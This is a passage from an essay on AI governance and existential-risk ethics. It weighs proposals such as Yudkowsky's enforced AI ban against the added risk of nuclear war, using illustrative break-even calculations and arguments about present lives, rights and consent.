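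People might still learn the wrong lesson. After an AI-designed pandemic, governments might restrict biology laboratories and ignore the possibility of AI with its own goals. They might also put all advanced AI under one authority, which could make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely but a coup easier. If the disaster led to a war, countries might take more risks to build better AI than their enemies. Beckstead thought a catastrophe on this scale would be an extremely great loss to accept, even in exchange for better preparation against the same danger. We could try to learn from smaller accidents instead.

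### Mild lock-in and reversible disasters

Mild lock-in can do more expected harm than a disaster that is far more likely and kills hundreds of millions of people. In this table, which uses invented numbers, both make the world 10% worse at first, but the damage from the disaster will probably fade.

| | Mild lock-in | Reversible disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 5% | 30% |
| Immediate deaths | None | 500 million |
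| Initial reduction in value | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the reduction becomes permanent | 80% | 5% |
| Expected permanent loss | 0.40% | 0.15% |

The disaster is six times as likely, but its expected permanent loss is less than half as large. Damage that fades hardly changes the result. A 10% reduction lasting 200 years would remove only 0.002% of the value of a million-year future.

The ranking depends on how likely the lock-in is to last. If that chance is below 30%, the disaster has the larger expected loss. The disaster also causes an expected 150 million deaths, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today should rank it first.

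The disaster could also make the mild lock-in more likely. If frightened voters gave their leaders emergency powers afterward, and this raised the chance of the lock-in from 5% to 10%, the disaster's expected permanent loss would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%.

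## When is it worth risking a survivable catastrophe to avoid extinction?

Some policies would make extinction less likely but a survivable catastrophe more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in TIME magazine in March 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He argued that countries in the agreement should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a forbidden data centre built by a country outside it. He wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and to say openly that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of a nuclear exchange.

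According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own policy might cause. Other critics said he wanted to use nuclear weapons against data centres. He calls this a fabrication in an April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that a conventional missile would be enough, and he counts the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons among the great triumphs since the Second World War.

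Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building a data centre that nobody can monitor. He says the United States and China should warn that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, and he doesn't think the possibility is a good enough reason to let the project continue.

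He went further in a reply on Twitter. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the reply because he worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. He didn't address how likely the survivors would be to reach the stars or how good their civilization would be.

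### The trade in numbers

Suppose a policy lowers the risk of extinction by AI by 2 percentage points and raises the risk of a nuclear war that humanity would survive by 10 points. If the war's loss fraction is *L*, the change in the future's expected value is

0.02 − 0.10 × *L*,

as a share of what the future would be worth without either catastrophe.

| Loss fraction of the war | Effect of the policy on the future's value |
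|---|---|
| 0% (full recovery) | +2.0% |
| 5% | +1.5% |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | −1.0% |
| 42% | −2.2% |

The policy breaks even at 20%, and published estimates for nuclear war range from 7% to 42%. So two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about the policy because one expects survivors to recover more completely.

The formula slightly undervalues the policy because it ignores the chance that both catastrophes happen. If the initial risks are 10% for extinction by AI and 5% for war, and the two are independent, the break-even point is 21.5%. The correction is larger, and in the other direction, if AI would replace humanity with a civilization worth 30% as much. Reducing the AI risk would then gain only 1.4 points, and the policy would break even at 14%.

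*L* hardly matters to Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI under present conditions. If a ban reduced that risk from 90% to 40%, the 50-point reduction would far outweigh a 10-point increase in the risk of war, even if the war destroyed the whole value of the future. A reader who commented on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* similarly wrote that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk from AI is about 1%, and support them if it is 50% or more.

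*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which a country regards nuclear war, takeover by misaligned AI and complete defeat by a rival as equally bad. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because countries would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If nuclear war were treated as equal to extinction, *L* would be 1 and the policy above would lose 8% of the future's value.

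The gain of 2 points also assumes that the threat works. A nuclear power might decide that the other countries were bluffing, hide its data centres and speed up its research. The policy would then have made war more likely without reducing the danger from AI. If there is an even chance of the threat failing, the expected gain falls to 1 point and the break-even point to 10%.

Governments that feared AI enough to risk a nuclear war would also have other options, such as cutting off the supply of chips, imposing sanctions or spending far more on safety research. Suppose those measures alone would lower the AI risk by 1.5 points and raise the risk of war by 1 point. Adding the threat of airstrikes would then lower the AI risk by only another 0.5 points, while raising the risk of war by another 9. The threat would be worth adding only if the war's loss fraction were below about 6%.

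### When faster AI development lowers other risks

The same arithmetic can favour building AI sooner. Suppose faster development raises the risk of extinction from AI by 2 percentage points but, by speeding up work on vaccines and disease detection, lowers the risk of a survivable pandemic by 10 points. Faster development then loses 2% of the future's expected value if humanity would recover fully from the pandemic, but gains 1% if the pandemic's loss fraction is 30%. The break-even loss fraction is 20%, and it falls to 15% if faster development also prevents half a point of extinction risk from disease.

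In the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, a reader warned that a halt could delay treatments for ageing and might even lead to technological stagnation. Permanent stagnation would be a very large loss, but slower development would only delay most of the benefits of AI. Faster development avoids the risk that civilization would face during the extra years of waiting.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use Metaculus forecasts to derive a 7.6% chance that, by 2100, an engineered disease will reduce the world's population by at least a tenth within five years. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that is about 0.1 percentage points per year, so getting perfect protection ten years earlier would prevent about 1 point of risk. With a loss fraction of 20%, this would justify adding at most 0.2 points to the risk of extinction by AI. The forecast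 doesn't cover every danger that AI might reduce, and the risk may be concentrated in the next few years, but a benefit of 10 points from a short acceleration looks too high.

Faster development could also make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other could strike back. AI-based intelligence might locate an opponent's missiles and submarines, making a surprise attack on them more tempting. Countries might also use military force to stop attacks by AI-guided weapons. In a race, governments would have less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. If faster development lowered pandemic risk by 10 percentage points but raised nuclear war risk by 6, and both catastrophes had the same loss fraction, the break-even point would rise from 20% to 50%.

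The net change in war risk also matters for a ban on advanced AI. If enforcing the ban added 10 percentage points of war risk but ending the AI race removed 4, the net increase would be 6 points, and the ban would break even at a loss fraction of 33%.

### What a war would do to AI

So far *L* has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on what happens to AI after the war. Bombs might destroy chip factories and data centres, which would delay advanced AI and give people longer to make it safe. But the survivors might build it under worse governments, or in a race between enemies, as Tomasik fears.

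Suppose the chance of recovery, *R*, is 97% and the relative value of a surviving future, *Q*, is 95%. With the policy but without the war, the risk of extinction from AI would be 8%. The table shows how the war's loss fraction changes with the AI risk the survivors face.

| Risk of extinction by AI after the war | Loss fraction of the war |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 24.9% |

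The policy remains worthwhile even if the war doubles the danger from AI, but not if it triples it. A war over the ban might well triple the danger, since it would probably destroy the international agreement that had kept it low. However, a war that destroyed most of the world's chip production could also achieve much of what the ban was for. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly industry recovers compared with trust between countries. A country that rebuilt its chip factories in ten years might take much longer to trust its former enemies.

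### Which worlds survive

A policy also changes the mix of worlds that survive. The economist Philip Trammell argued in a 2018 forum post, *Which World Gets Saved*, that the value of preventing an extinction depends on what kind of world was in danger. MacAskill's example of well-run and badly run worlds uses the same idea.

Trammell compares two hypotheses about human psychology. If people can become steadily more peaceful, the future may be very good. If some rage will always remain, the future may contain endless wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a war that kills everyone is more likely in the violent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two hypotheses are equally likely and that the peaceful future is worth 100 and the violent one −40. Preventing extinction by an asteroid then saves a future worth 30 on average. If nine in ten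 worlds that would die in a nuclear war are violent, preventing that war saves a future worth −26 on average. Trammell compares extinction in such a case to a "fuse" that cuts the power, turning off the lights before a fire can burn the family.

Readers pointed out that this argument infers too much from a war. Nuclear war could start by accident, and someone who starts one deliberately may be reacting to an unusual situation that is weak evidence of how people will behave in a thousand years. Trammell agreed that preventing accidental wars might be much like deflecting asteroids. Another reader expected careful analysis to shift attention from nuclear war towards AI, but doubted that more than a few days' study would be worthwhile, because it would soon run into questions nobody can answer.

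The argument is more useful for adjusting the trade-off than for deciding whether humanity deserves to survive. The worlds where AI would cause extinction without the ban may be ones where companies are reckless and governments cooperate badly. If their futures are worth 60% of the average, the gain from saving them falls from 2 points to 1.2, and the break-even point falls to 12%. But the wars would also happen mostly in worlds where countries cooperate badly. If those futures are worth 60% of the average too, the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion, and the break-even point stays at 20%.

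If the future would be worse than nothing, extinction would end the suffering, but a war that leaves survivors might only make people crueller. The fuse comparison therefore doesn't apply to such a war.

Even without a war, the ban could also change the worlds it saves. If enforcing it required permanent surveillance that made the future 1% worse, about half of the 2-point gain would disappear. The world government in Forethought's example has the same kind of drawback. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. That precedent is encouraging, but chips and software may be harder to track than uranium. In this respect, Trammell prefers efforts to widen people's moral concern. These lower the risk of extinction only if they make people kinder, so the worlds they save tend to be good.

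### Counting the people alive now

The trade looks very different if we count deaths instead of the value of the distant future. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by 2 percentage points prevents 160 million deaths in expectation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by Rodriguez that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people through famine. Raising the probability of that war by 10 percentage points adds 550 million deaths in expectation. A government that cared only about people alive today should therefore reject the policy, even if civilization would recover completely.

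The break-even rule also works for deaths if we replace the loss fraction with the share of humanity that the war would kill. The policy breaks even at 20%, or 1.6 billion deaths, so it fails here, where the share is 69%. Shulman expects a less deadly famine than Rodriguez does, but still billions of deaths, so the policy would probably fail on his view too. North Korea's 50 bombs might well kill fewer than 1.6 billion people if no other country joined in, so Yudkowsky's own example is easier to defend than the full nuclear exchange in his article.

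Someone who cares about both present lives and the long-term future can combine the two. Let *w* be the share of extinction's badness that comes from the deaths of people alive today, and *D* the share of those people whom the war would kill. The war is then as bad as

*w* × *D* + (1 − *w*) × *L*

extinctions. If *D* is 69% and *L* is 5%, this reaches 20% when *w* is about 24%. A person who thinks present deaths account for more than a quarter of what is bad about extinction should reject the policy, although it would increase the expected value of the long-term future by 1.5%. A total utilitarian who expects a vast future would set *w* close to zero and accept it.

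Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle such questions to see that they should spend more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the chance of one this century at 17% or more, using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

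They then apply standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, to a set of measures including safer laboratories, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

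With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. They don't defend their judgment about the size of the reduction in detail. But the argument doesn't rely on assumptions about how long humanity will last or whether the damage would be permanent.

The two ways of counting can still favour different risks. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, so about one such war in fifty would be existential. Someone who counted only those wars would assign nuclear war a loss fraction of about 2% and give it much less priority than it gets in cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley add that a war could leave humanity more vulnerable to later dangers and worsen the societies that shape the future. If these effects raise the loss fraction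 to 10%, the expected long-term loss from nuclear war is 0.5% of the future's value, five times as much as before. Including lasting damage therefore brings the two ways of counting closer together.

Counting present lives doesn't always favour caution about war over caution about AI. In the reverse choice, cutting the risk of a pandemic that would kill half of humanity by 10 points saves 400 million lives in expectation, while adding 2 points of extinction risk loses 160 million. Going faster with AI then looks good even if survivors of the pandemic would recover completely. A more realistic cut of 1 point would save only 40 million lives, which would make going faster look bad.

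### Rights, consent and who bears the risk

In all these calculations, a large enough gain can outweigh the deaths of billions of people. Ord's framework can estimate how much value is at stake, but it leaves out rights and absolute rules, so people must decide separately whether a particular way of pursuing that value is permissible.

Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that an enormous imagined future can make any present suffering look insignificant. A billion deaths are almost nothing beside 10⁵⁸ future lives, and Haldar calls this way of thinking "guilt-laundering". One reply is that extinction would also kill everyone alive today, so preventing it benefits them too. That reply works if the policy saves more present lives than it takes. It fails for the policy above with a full US–Russian war, which in expectation kills 390 million more present people than it saves and can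 be justified only by counting people who might exist later.

Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. On that view, a country that bombs a data centre and sets off a war does something worse than one that lets a dangerous project continue, even if the expected losses are equal. A commenter on *That Alien Message* replies that the bombing country didn't cause the nuclear war. The commenter argues that if a government sincerely sees a project as a greater threat than nuclear war, offers a safer compromise and then destroys the project, whoever escalates is to blame for a nuclear response.

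This may be a fair way to divide blame between the two governments. But a nuclear winter could starve people in countries that took no part in the war, and knowing whom to blame wouldn't help them. They have a claim against both sides. The argument is also open to abuse, since many governments could sincerely believe that a rival's weapons or research threatened them more than war would.

Those people never agreed to the risk, but they didn't agree to let companies build superintelligent AI either. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argues that a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international treaties. Either choice exposes billions of people to a danger they didn't accept, so the lack of consent can't by itself show which one is right. But it gives governments a strong reason to decide in public, to involve as many countries as possible, and to compensate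 poorer countries for giving up technology they might have used. The hardest case is attacking a country that never signed the treaty. Because that country has broken no promise, the attack requires the much stronger claim that its project endangers everyone.

Yudkowsky wants the threat of force to be so clear that every government can avoid it. By contrast, he rejects attacks by individuals, partly because they wouldn't stop other researchers and companies from carrying on. One reader replied that states can also use force capriciously, especially when nobody can hold them to account. To meet this objection, a treaty would need, besides a clear warning, inspectors whom both sides trusted and a way for the accused country to show that its data centre was harmless before anyone attacked it.

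Shulman and Thornley treat consent as a matter of what voters would accept. A policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it. They propose that governments fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, plus anything else that citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters that would help survivors rebuild. In their view, people who care most about the future should try to persuade others to pay more, but should commit to respecting what citizens decide.

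Opinions may be open to persuasion. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when asked to suppose that the future would be much better than the present. But people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad could still reject a 10-point increase in the risk of nuclear war. And an American majority, however large, couldn't consent on behalf of people in other countries who would starve.
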